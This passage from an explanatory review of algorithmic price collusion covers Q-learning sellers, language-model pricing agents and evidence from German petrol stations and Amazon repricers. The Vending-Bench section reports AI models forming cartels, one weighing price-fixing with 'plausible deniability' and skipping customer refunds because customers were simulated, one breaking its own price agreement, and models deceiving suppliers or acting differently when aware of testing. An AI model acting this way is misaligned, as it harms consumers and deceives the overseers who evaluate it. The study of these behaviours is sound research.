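Outsiders would struggle to detect either. Public market data don't show which orders came from the same trader, and a regulator can't rerun a trading day with one order changed. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or comparing forced deviations across matched markets, which would be less precise.

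## Whether collusive pricing survives new rivals and changed markets

Most of the simulations described so far tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. The agents' price wars could therefore be part of a general strategy for protecting profits, or a routine that works only with those partners.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether agents can learn to collude while their market keeps changing, whether a frozen policy works against a rival it did not train with, and whether agents that keep learning rebuild collusion with that rival. A changing market mainly makes collusion harder to discover. Calvano and colleagues found that random entry and exit weakened it badly, whereas random swings in demand reduced the profit gain only from 85 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Freezing the policy is the better test for a memorised routine, because the agent has to rely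 on what it has already learned. Letting the agent keep learning is more relevant to whether it has a persistent goal, because only an agent that is still learning can find a new way to reach that goal.

### Frozen policies with a new partner

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 prices to choose from. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, from 1.0 to 1.7 per unit. Both sellers in a pair had the same cost. Quality always exceeded cost by 1, so pairs with higher costs also had better products and could earn just as much.

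In training, the average profit gain was between 70 and 87 per cent, depending on the cost level. Forced price cuts led to the familiar price wars, followed by a gradual return to high prices.

The researchers took one agent from each of two separately trained pairs, put them together at a random starting point and switched off learning. At first, costs and demand stayed the same, and each agent's new rival had trained in exactly the same way. Profits over the next 1,000 rounds averaged close to the competitive level, and waiting for prices to settle again made no difference.

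The researchers then paired agents that had trained at different cost levels. The average profit gain was 72 per cent lower than in training. Oddly, collusion broke down most when the two agents' costs were equal or nearly equal. But the gains that remained when the costs differed more went mainly to the agent with the lower cost, so they are poor evidence that the two were cooperating.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, in which each policy fits the partner it trained with too closely. Pairs that settled on the same high price had learned very different price wars. Suppose one agent has learned to return to the high price two rounds after a cut, and another has learned to wait three. If they meet, the first returns while the second is still charging a low price. The first agent responds as it would to a new price cut and lowers its price again, just as the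 second raises its own.

The breakdown alone doesn't show that the agents lack a goal, because two people with different ideas about how long a price war should last might fail in the same way at first. A rival with a simple, known strategy gives a cleaner test. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents with the usual 15 prices, then tested the frozen agents against a program that played the grim trigger, meaning it punished any price cut permanently. A patient seller earns the most against this program by keeping its price high, but 77 per cent of the agents undercut the program within four rounds.

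A frozen agent can't learn that a rival will never return to high prices after a price cut, so this result describes the agent's existing policy, not what it could have learned with more training. It suggests that the policy relies on one partner's tendency to return to high prices.

Rematching also gave much the same result as in the earlier study. Prices were 67 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in the original pairs, but only 13 per cent between agents that had not trained together. Pairing agents that had charged the same high price in training raised this only to 14 per cent.

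Even the partners an agent had trained with could be exploited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner, with the partner's policy frozen, and found that it would raise the agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported only 0.2 per cent, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret as the gain from departing once from the usual policy and then returning to it. Their own figure allows any number of departures. Repeated departures would also explain why Courthoud's retrained sellers could exploit their old partners. Insufficient training accounts for some of the gap between the two figures, since the gain was 10.4 per cent in five pairs that trained until their policies were stable. A single price cut still lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, so the price wars deter an isolated cut but often fail to deter a well-planned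 series of cuts.

The recovery after a price war is also weaker evidence of a strategy than it seems. When the researchers filled the agents' tables with random numbers and forced a price change, prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70 per cent of trials. With trained pairs, they did so in 99 per cent, and took about 5 rounds instead of 14. Training clearly has an effect, but any two fixed policies with a limited number of prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern, and often it is the same one they followed before the price change.

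### Agents that see only their own last price

Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion carry over to new rivals by restricting each agent to observing only its own previous price. At the higher cost levels, training still produced high profits, and these hardly changed when the frozen agents were paired with rivals they had not trained against.

Under the restriction, an agent can distinguish only 20 situations instead of 400, which leaves much less room for overfitting. The frozen agent's prices also no longer depend on its rival's. For example, if its policy is to charge 1.80 after charging either 1.60 or 1.80, it stays at 1.80 once it gets there, whatever its rival charges. Its pricing could change in a new pairing only if a different starting price led it elsewhere, and the researchers confirmed that this seldom happened.

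This kind of persistence isn't evidence of a goal, because an agent that can't see its rival's price would keep its own price high even against a rival that undercut it in every round, and even if it then earned less than under competition. When the restricted agents went on learning with their new partners, they earned less than when their policies were frozen. Further learning seems to have undermined the high prices, as it would if the agents had never properly tested whether undercutting was profitable.

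Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on how to design their algorithms, for example on what information the algorithms receive, and then training them separately. A competition authority would then have to look for contact between the firms' engineers that took place before the algorithms set any prices in the market.

### Learning again

Agents that see both prices can resume colluding if they keep learning. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let them update their tables, still without random exploration, profits rose above the competitive level within the first 1,000 rounds. By the time prices settled, much of the collusion had returned. This also happened between sellers with different costs, whose average profit gains ended up between 65 and 88 per cent.

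Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, cite earlier findings that collusion between rematched agents fades at first but can re-emerge after roughly 40,000 rounds. If prices change every 15 minutes, that is about 14 months, which is a long time for a shop but less than a tenth of the original training time.

The time saved doesn't prove that the agents carried over anything useful, because much of the original training was random pricing, which the rematched agents skipped. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the old policies contribute nothing to the new learning, but a test with learning switched off can't show that. The table from which an agent derives its policy may hold good estimates of what various prices earn, even if the policy responds poorly to the new rival.

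### Choosing a policy before meeting the rival

Firms can choose among many trained policies and decide how fast the chosen one keeps learning. Luo and colleagues studied these choices as a game between two firms.

They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting policies into three types. "Colluding" policies had earned high profits with their training partners but did badly against a rival that exploited them as well as possible. "Robust colluding" policies did well in both cases. "Less colluding" policies had earned little with their partners. A firm could choose any of the three types with a slow, medium or fast learning rate. It could also choose a fast learner with a random starting policy, for ten options in total.

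The researchers then simulated every combination of options many times, with each run lasting 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices are set every 15 minutes. They never paired agents that had trained together. The resulting profits show which option does best against each of the others, and therefore which combinations are equilibria, where neither firm would gain by switching.

| Cost per unit | Choices in equilibrium | Profit gain |
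|---|---|---|
| **Both 1** | Both firms use colluding policies that learn fast | about 70% |
| **Both 1, another equilibrium** | Both pick at random between fast colluding policies and robust ones | about 50% |
| **One 1, the other 0.8** | The high-cost firm mostly uses a robust policy, and the low-cost firm a less colluding one | collusion doesn't persist |

So collusion can survive a change of partner even if each firm picks its software purely in its own interest. But collusion declined when both firms' costs were 0.8, which made undercutting more attractive even though the costs were still equal. It also declined when the firms had only 3,000 rounds, because they had less time to adapt and a robust policy was safer.

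The breakdown with unequal costs seems to conflict with earlier results. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 76 per cent when one seller's costs were half the other's. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the firms' freedom to choose their policies, since a low-cost seller does better with one that competes. But their agents also faced unfamiliar opponents and had far less time, so the choice of policy may not be the whole reason. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' study, sellers with higher costs also had higher quality, so all the sellers could earn the same amount. Luo and colleagues kept quality equal, which gave the low-cost seller an advantage.

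The 70 per cent is also hard to treat as collusion that the agents rebuilt, because the researchers rescaled each table before play began so that its highest value matched the profits from full collusion. Such optimistic starting values can produce high prices without any threat of punishment, as in the study by Asker and colleagues. With lower starting values, the firms' choices shifted towards robust policies and collusion fell. Two fast learners that started with random policies also reached a profit gain of about 65 per cent when they played each other, almost as much as the trained ones. Training evidently wasn't needed for high prices, although it did protect agents from exploitation, since most trained policies did well at the expense of the random ones.

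### Rivals with better software

A firm could also choose a different kind of algorithm. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) simulated a market in which sellers decide how much to produce instead of what to charge. Q-learning agents cooperated less when they explored more during training. The study also tested actor-critic algorithms, which use one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. These consistently did better than Q-learning, and some of the more advanced algorithms exploited the agents that seemed to collude.

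Both sides learned while they competed, so continued learning doesn't necessarily protect a Q-learner from a more capable rival. Den Boer and colleagues' experiment with the bandit algorithm Exp3 had suggested the same. A firm that cares only about its own profit would therefore abandon the Q-learner, and if every firm did so, the market could become competitive. But this isn't the only equilibrium, and Abada and colleagues suggest that firms which all settle for overly simple software might be colluding through that choice.

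Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a version of UCB that takes past prices into account. These algorithms colluded more than the Q-learners did, but a Q-learner with a random starting policy could exploit most of them. An algorithm's high profits against similar algorithms are therefore a poor guide to its profits against a different kind.

### Human sellers

Human rivals are a harder test in another way, because they can work out what a frozen policy does and adapt to it. In the experiments in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, the algorithms had learned by playing each other beforehand and no longer updated their policies. In each round, 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4, bought one item each from the cheapest seller. Sellers had no costs and charged whole-number prices, and the competitive price was 1.

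| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| **Two people** | 2.48 |
| **One person and one algorithm** | 2.61 |
| **Two algorithms** | 3.97 |
| **Three people** | 1.86 |
| **Two people and one algorithm** | 1.32 |
| **One person and two algorithms** | 2.48 |
| **Three algorithms** | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change prices, which came close to the monopoly level only when both sellers were algorithms. In markets with three sellers, the presence of a single algorithm was associated with lower prices, because the two people rarely managed to coordinate their responses to it.

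The algorithm played a version of win-stay-lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4, or everyone had charged 1, in the previous round. Otherwise it charged 1. A person facing one such algorithm could exploit it by charging 3 when it charged 4 and 1 when it charged 1. This earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 earned by always charging 4. Even so, an estimated 29 per cent of people exploited the algorithm, while 61 per cent cooperated with it. Against two algorithms, exploitation earns 100 on average and cooperation only 80, but the estimated share of exploiters was the same.

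When a person exploits it, a single algorithm earns nothing in one round and 30 in the next. It would earn twice as much on average by always charging 1, but it returns to a price of 4 every second round for as long as the game lasts. This habit was once useful but no longer is, and a Q-learner that was still updating its table would have a chance to break it.

The people also faced new partners, as each played three games, each with a different person. Average prices between two people rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third. Within 53 rounds, the players had evidently learned something about the market that they could use with strangers.

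However, a frozen policy can still collude with a rival it has never met in training. For these experiments, the researcher looked for a policy that earned well and responded correctly in as many situations as possible, including ones that rarely arose in training. The 100 best two-seller policies by this standard all followed the same rule. If two of them met after prices of 3 and 2, both would charge 1 in the next round and 4 from then on, so collusion would survive the change of rival without further learning. This may work only in simple markets, because with 15 or 20 prices there are many more ways to respond to a price cut. Some of the strategy's generality also comes from the researcher's selection.

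### How to tell a habit from a learning process with a goal

The breakdown of collusion between strangers suggests that Q-learning leaves each agent with a habit fitted to one partner. The rebuilding of collusion suggests that the goal-like part is the learning process, which keeps moving the policy towards higher profits, and that the habit is only its latest product. Both can be true under Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because a training process can meet that definition even if the frozen policy it produces does not.

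Further tests on agents whose learning has been switched off can't settle whether the learning process deserves this description, because their policies should fail with most rivals they didn't train with either way. Seeing high prices return once learning resumes isn't enough either, since learning errors can also raise prices. The experiment has to change which pricing strategies are profitable while the agents are learning again.

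An experimenter could rematch agents from many trained pairs and turn learning back on, with some random exploration so that they can discover profitable price cuts. Some agents would keep a discount factor of 0.95, and for others it would drop to zero. Still others would face a program that answers each price cut with ten rounds of competitive pricing, or one that always undercuts.

| Condition | If learning pursues long-run profit | If high prices come from habit or error |
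|---|---|---|
| **Later profits stop counting** | Prices fall to about the competitive level | High prices return anyway |
| **The rival punishes price cuts** | The agent learns to keep its price high | The agent goes on undercutting |
| **The rival always undercuts** | The agent gives up the high price | The agent keeps going back to it |

The comparison could be spoiled if an agent keeps its old table of values when the discount factor changes from 0.95 to zero. A profit of 0.338 in every round is worth 0.338 / (1 − 0.95), or about 6.8, at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 0.338 at zero. The agent would therefore start with values 20 times too high, and that kind of optimism can itself cause high prices. Multiplying every value by 0.05 would remove most of the excess without changing the agent's policy.

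The experiment should also include agents with blank tables and the same settings. If the trained agents reach collusion sooner than the untrained ones, they have carried over something useful, though it could be information about demand rather than a strategy for dealing with rivals.

The learning process would probably pass at least the test with the discount factor. When Calvano and colleagues trained new agents that cared little about later profits, prices ended up much lower. But those agents had not previously learned to charge high prices.

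## Language models as pricing agents

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about its market and has to try thousands of prices to learn about it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained before it sets any prices. Its makers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, and then to give answers that people like. A firm puts the model in charge of prices by writing its goal in ordinary language in a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model learned about pricing from its training text, which very probably includes textbooks on competition and reports of price wars.

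The model's weights don't change while it sets prices, so strictly speaking it is a frozen policy. It can still adjust, because each new prompt includes the latest prices and profits. It can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds, while Q-learning agents took hundreds of thousands.

### GPT-4 in the Q-learning market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, and a history of up to 100 rounds showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, because the model keeps no memory between calls. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not suggest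 colluding or retaliating, or indicate that the competitor was also software.

The pricing experiments used GPT-4 because it performed best as a monopolist. It came close to the most profitable price in all three test runs, while four other models failed. One of them, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its three runs, and wrote in one refusal that its advice could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

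The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each, in December 2023 and January 2024. The "profit prompt" included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The "sales prompt" encouraged riskier experiments and included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, against a competitive price of 1.47. The profit gain works out at about 55 per cent. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

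In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. GPT-5.2 also priced well above the competitive level, at 1.79 on average, but its profit gain of about 43 per cent was smaller than GPT-4's.

The sales prompt gave the agents no new information. Agents with either prompt always answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more. An auction experiment isolates the effect of wording better, because its two prompts differed in only one clause. In a first-price auction, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent. Both statements are true of any such auction, so a bidder that calculated the consequences of its bids would have no reason to bid differently after reading either.

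The agents were also told the lowest bid that would have won. This feedback made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders competitive, but it wasn't enough to do the same for the first group of language-model bidders.

### What the plans say about price wars

The agents' plans contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. Nearly all of the 239 are about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60 per cent of them and also charged higher prices.

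To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so that step can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

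This is good evidence that written plans influence prices, but weaker evidence that they reveal a motive. The implanted sentences came from other runs, so they worked much like an extra instruction in the prompt. An agent can follow a sentence about price wars without having kept its earlier prices high for that reason. The effect was also small compared with the 0.22 gap between the average price under the sales prompt and the competitive price.

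The prices themselves show only mild retaliation. With the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents in one round was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next. With the sales prompt, the response was a fifth as large. If this were the whole response, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would see its rival settle only 2 cents lower, and its own profit would rise by almost 6 per cent under the demand formula. The agents therefore seem to overestimate the danger of a price war, although these figures are averages over ordinary price movements and agents may respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

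Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and found that the reliability of their stated reasoning had little to do with whether they colluded. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but gave a wrong account of how it chose prices. The model that described its choices most faithfully also priced above the competitive level.

Text that a model produces outside the pricing task is even weaker evidence of how it will behave in the task. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion if it helped set prices, and it replied no.

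### Impatient, uninformed and more numerous rivals

Firms in a real market would seldom use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time, in the same market and with ten runs for each combination. They used an openly available 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each agent its discount factor. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

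| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Lift above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Two that value only current profit** | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| **One patient, one that values only current profit** | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| **One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't** | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| **One large model, one with 14 billion parameters** | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
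| **A patient agent and a frozen Q-learner** | never | 1.51 | 2% |
| **A patient agent and a Q-learner still learning** | never | 1.58 | 8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | never | 1.51 | 3% |

Where prices never settled, the figure is the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted the effects of patience and data with a simple model in which any detected price cut ends collusion for good. With the profits from the earlier example of a cut from the monopoly price, a seller keeps its price high only if

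δ ≥ 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.115 × ρ)

where δ is its discount factor and ρ is the chance that its rival detects a cut. If detection is certain, the threshold is 0.39, as before. If the chance is one in ten, it rises to 0.87, and if the rival never notices, no amount of patience will do.

The 10 per cent lift with one impatient agent looks more like the result of the patient agent giving up profit than of an agreement between the two. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. By the demand formula, the impatient agent earned within about 1 per cent of the most it could have against that rival, while the patient one gave up about 5 per cent of its profit in every round.

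Differences in model size hardly affected the final price, although the models took more than twice as long to settle. The smaller model followed the larger one's pricing.

The conclusion that additional rivals break up collusion needs qualifying, because the lifts all use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers enter. If the market's other settings stayed the same, it would be about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against 1.31, the lift with five sellers is about 15 per cent instead of 3, even though they never settled on a common price. Four sellers that all charged 1.63 would have a profit gain of about 57 per cent, close to the 56 per cent that Calvano and colleagues found with four Q-learners. Three sellers averaged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three, but a language model might also pick 2.00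 for other reasons, because it is a round number.

Mixing algorithms prevented stable prices more clearly than it prevented high ones. The price increase was slightly larger when a language model competed with a Q-learner that was still learning than when two language models with unequal data competed with each other.

### One model that advises both sellers

In these experiments, nobody retrained the language models on what the sellers earned. A vendor that supplies several competing shops might retrain models this way, which could raise prices through the same error that affects synchronised bandits.

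Suppose one model advises both sellers in the lucky bandit's market, where the high price looks better if the sellers' prices match in more than five sixths of rounds. The vendor regularly retrains the model to favour the advice that earned sellers more. The model leans towards the high price in half of the rounds and the low price in the rest, and its advice to each seller follows this shared leaning 95 per cent of the time. The prices then match in about 90 per cent of rounds, so retraining strengthens the preference for the high price. If the advice follows the leaning only 90 per cent of the time, the prices match in 82 per cent of rounds and retraining favours the low price. The vendor's customers would probably want consistent advice, which in this example raises prices.

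### Price agreements between simulated vending machines

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents could influence each other only through prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language models selling metal to other language models colluded more when they could talk to each other, and that regulatory oversight reduced collusion. Groups that mixed different models did not always collude less than groups that used a single model.

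The best-known tests of current models come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It is prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. According to Claude World, a fan site, it persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Later models behaved differently:

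| Results published in 2026 | Models in the Arena | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited the other three |
| **June** | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them all, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it |
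| **September** | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also wrote that it could skip a payment to customers because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently in a real shop, so it is hard to infer real-world cartel rates from these results.

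A TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026) describes the broken agreement in July. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechFeed, it finished first with about $7,400, narrowly ahead of Opus 5. A Q-learner could also learn to undercut by a cent, but it could not first message its rivals and persuade them to raise their prices.

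Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in a September test and rejected it every time. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals and played only four games, but its written rejections suggest that the model had changed, not just its opportunities to collude. The test still measured success the same way, so whether a model colludes evidently depends a good deal on how its maker trained it. All three models in the September test still deceived suppliers.

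### Real shops run by language models

Live trials have been small. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. By August 2025, language models were setting the prices in seven real vending machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). These machines stood in the offices of AI and related companies, where they probably had no rival machine to collude with. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent and run their own businesses in the real world. The 15 businesses it lists have made 12 sales in total, and all have lost money.

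Larger firms have started to use related tools. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters of generative AI in pricing. Keppo and colleagues think these uses are too recent to have produced enough public data to be useful.

### Calculation or imitation

Language models provide poor evidence that a pricing system found its own strategy. Researchers can start a Q-learner with an empty table, but they can't easily remove what a language model has already absorbed about pricing. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while others preferred to undercut. A model that merely continued its prompt in the style of a competent manager might therefore charge the same prices as one that worked out the consequences of each price.

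One experiment gives better evidence that the agents are sensitive to consequences. When Keppo and colleagues told new agents to value only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level without any retraining, whereas a Q-learner would first have to relearn its values. However, textbooks teach that sellers with no interest in the future compete, so the agents may have recognised the situation instead of calculating what to do. Fish and colleagues tried a milder instruction, that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans became more likely to mention price wars. Even quite impatient sellers can sustain high prices in this market, so the unchanged price is not a failure to respond, but the increase in mentions of price wars is odd.

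Two language-model agents can also reach high prices within about 200 rounds without having interacted before, whereas Q-learners lose most of their collusive profit when paired with an unfamiliar agent. This contrast is weaker when both language-model agents are copies of one model, because they have the same training and tend to interpret a situation the same way.

A better test would keep the prompt the same and change the market. Once two agents had settled on high prices, the experimenter could replace one with a program that never reacts to price cuts. An agent that calculates should discover within a few dozen rounds that undercutting now raises its profit, while an agent that imitates cautious managers should keep its price high to avoid a price war, even though the program would never start one. The experimenter would also have to run the test with both of Fish and colleagues' prompts,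 because one reminds the agent that lower prices sell more, and an agent that undercuts only with that prompt is responding to the reminder.

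## Evidence from markets where pricing software is in use

Researchers can retrain a simulated seller, hide its rival's prices from it or force it to cut its price. But when they study the software that petrol stations and online shops use, they can usually see only the prices it sets. Several studies have found higher prices after sellers automated their pricing, but the researchers either couldn't observe the software or knew that it followed fixed rules.

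### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these reports from about 16,000 stations between 2016 and 2018. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

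The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price. For each of these measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes came within four weeks of each other. By this test, 3,323 stations adopted the software, over half of them in the spring or summer of 2017.

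Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, and an ordinary regression showed hardly any effect on their margins. To correct for these differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions around any single station. But the estimates would be wrong if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

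The margin here is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, and it averaged about 8.3 cents a litre without the software.

| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin, cents per litre | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **One station, which adopts** | +0.3 (not significant) | +4 |
| **Several stations, effect on an adopter** | +0.9 | +11 |
| **Two stations, one adopts** | −0.8 (not significant) | −10 |
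| **Two stations, both adopt** | +3.2 | +38 |

If the software only tracked costs or predicted demand better, stations without a nearby rival should have gained too. The first two rows are weak evidence that they didn't, because the difference of 0.6 cents is about as large as its margin of error. The contrast between the last two rows is more convincing, but both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from about 10 to 66 per cent.

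The estimate has also changed between versions. Assad's 2020 working paper put it at 28 per cent, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats that figure. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted, which used four measures of pricing behaviour. In that version, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, and by almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. MSI's announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30 per cent for the same markets. The pattern has changed less than the numbers. The published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), also reports that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

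### Why margins took a year to rise

In the 2021 version, margins in postcodes where both stations adopted pricing software were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last increase was significant at the 5 per cent level. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn tacit collusion, since the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study also learned slowly. They add that if the algorithms had instead failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high from the start and might have fallen later.

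That last argument is inconclusive, because learning errors can also raise prices gradually, as they did with the synchronised bandits. People could also have caused the delay. The researchers themselves cite human cartels, including one among vitamin producers, that took years to raise prices. Station owners may have spent a year adjusting the software, although one vendor says 80 to 90 per cent of them keep its default settings.

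The stations' reactions to each other are better evidence of learning. Where both stations adopted the software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. There was no such increase for price rises. The station that usually charged more had undercut the other on about a tenth of days, but it almost stopped doing so after both adopted. The chance of a quick response to a price cut also grew over time, from 6 percentage points above its pre-adoption level in the first six months to 23 points above it after a year.

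A price-matching rule could produce the quick responses and make undercutting pointless without any learning. The rule by itself wouldn't explain why the responses became more common. Somebody would have had to change it or switch it on more often, which price data can't rule out.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers never observed the software. A trade magazine reported that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany". In a2i's published description, a neural network learns how prices, traffic and other inputs relate to results, and the program then sets prices to meet the station's goals. The description doesn't mention trying out prices to learn from the results.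 Assad and colleagues point out that, in theory, algorithms can't reach a collusive equilibrium if they only learn passively from rivals' past behaviour and then choose the best price for the moment. So even if a2i's program did set German prices, it may not have been able to learn to collude.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

A 2017 European Commission report, cited in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of these used pricing software, so more than a third of all online firms used it. The report's figures don't give a share for Amazon's sellers. Fixed if-then rules remain far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning.

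When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the page features one offer, usually the cheapest, in a "Buy Box", so the obvious pricing rule is to undercut the cheapest rival by a cent. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, sellers that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by almost 10 per cent.

Some repricing companies also offer a rule that regularly raises the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers of a toy each pay $10 per unit and take turns changing their prices. One always undercuts the other by $1, but never goes below $10. The other also undercuts by $1, but resets its price to $20 when it would otherwise have to go below $15. Their prices fall from $20 to $15 in $1 steps, and then the cycle repeats. The cheaper offer costs $16.67 on average, whereas two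 sellers that only undercut would end up at $10.

Musolff found that when a seller facing fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting rule, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. The price cycles that such rules produce were rare, even in a sample of products with at least one automated seller. Like a price-matching rule, the rules in the toy example would keep running if they stopped being profitable, unless the merchant or the software company changed them.

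A company that supplies pricing software can influence prices without setting the pricing rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues had people design pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Most of the features the researchers added, such as warnings about price wars, led people to choose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules. The average price was highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. The advice that comes with pricing software can therefore raise prices after firms adopt it.

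### Fast and slow sellers

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even though the sellers compete.

The simulated market of Hansen and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week, while the other uses a program that immediately charges the most profitable price in response. If the slow seller charges p, the program charges 0.267 + p / 3. By that market's demand formula, the slow seller's sales are then

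0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6 × (0.267 + p / 3) = 0.64 − 0.7p

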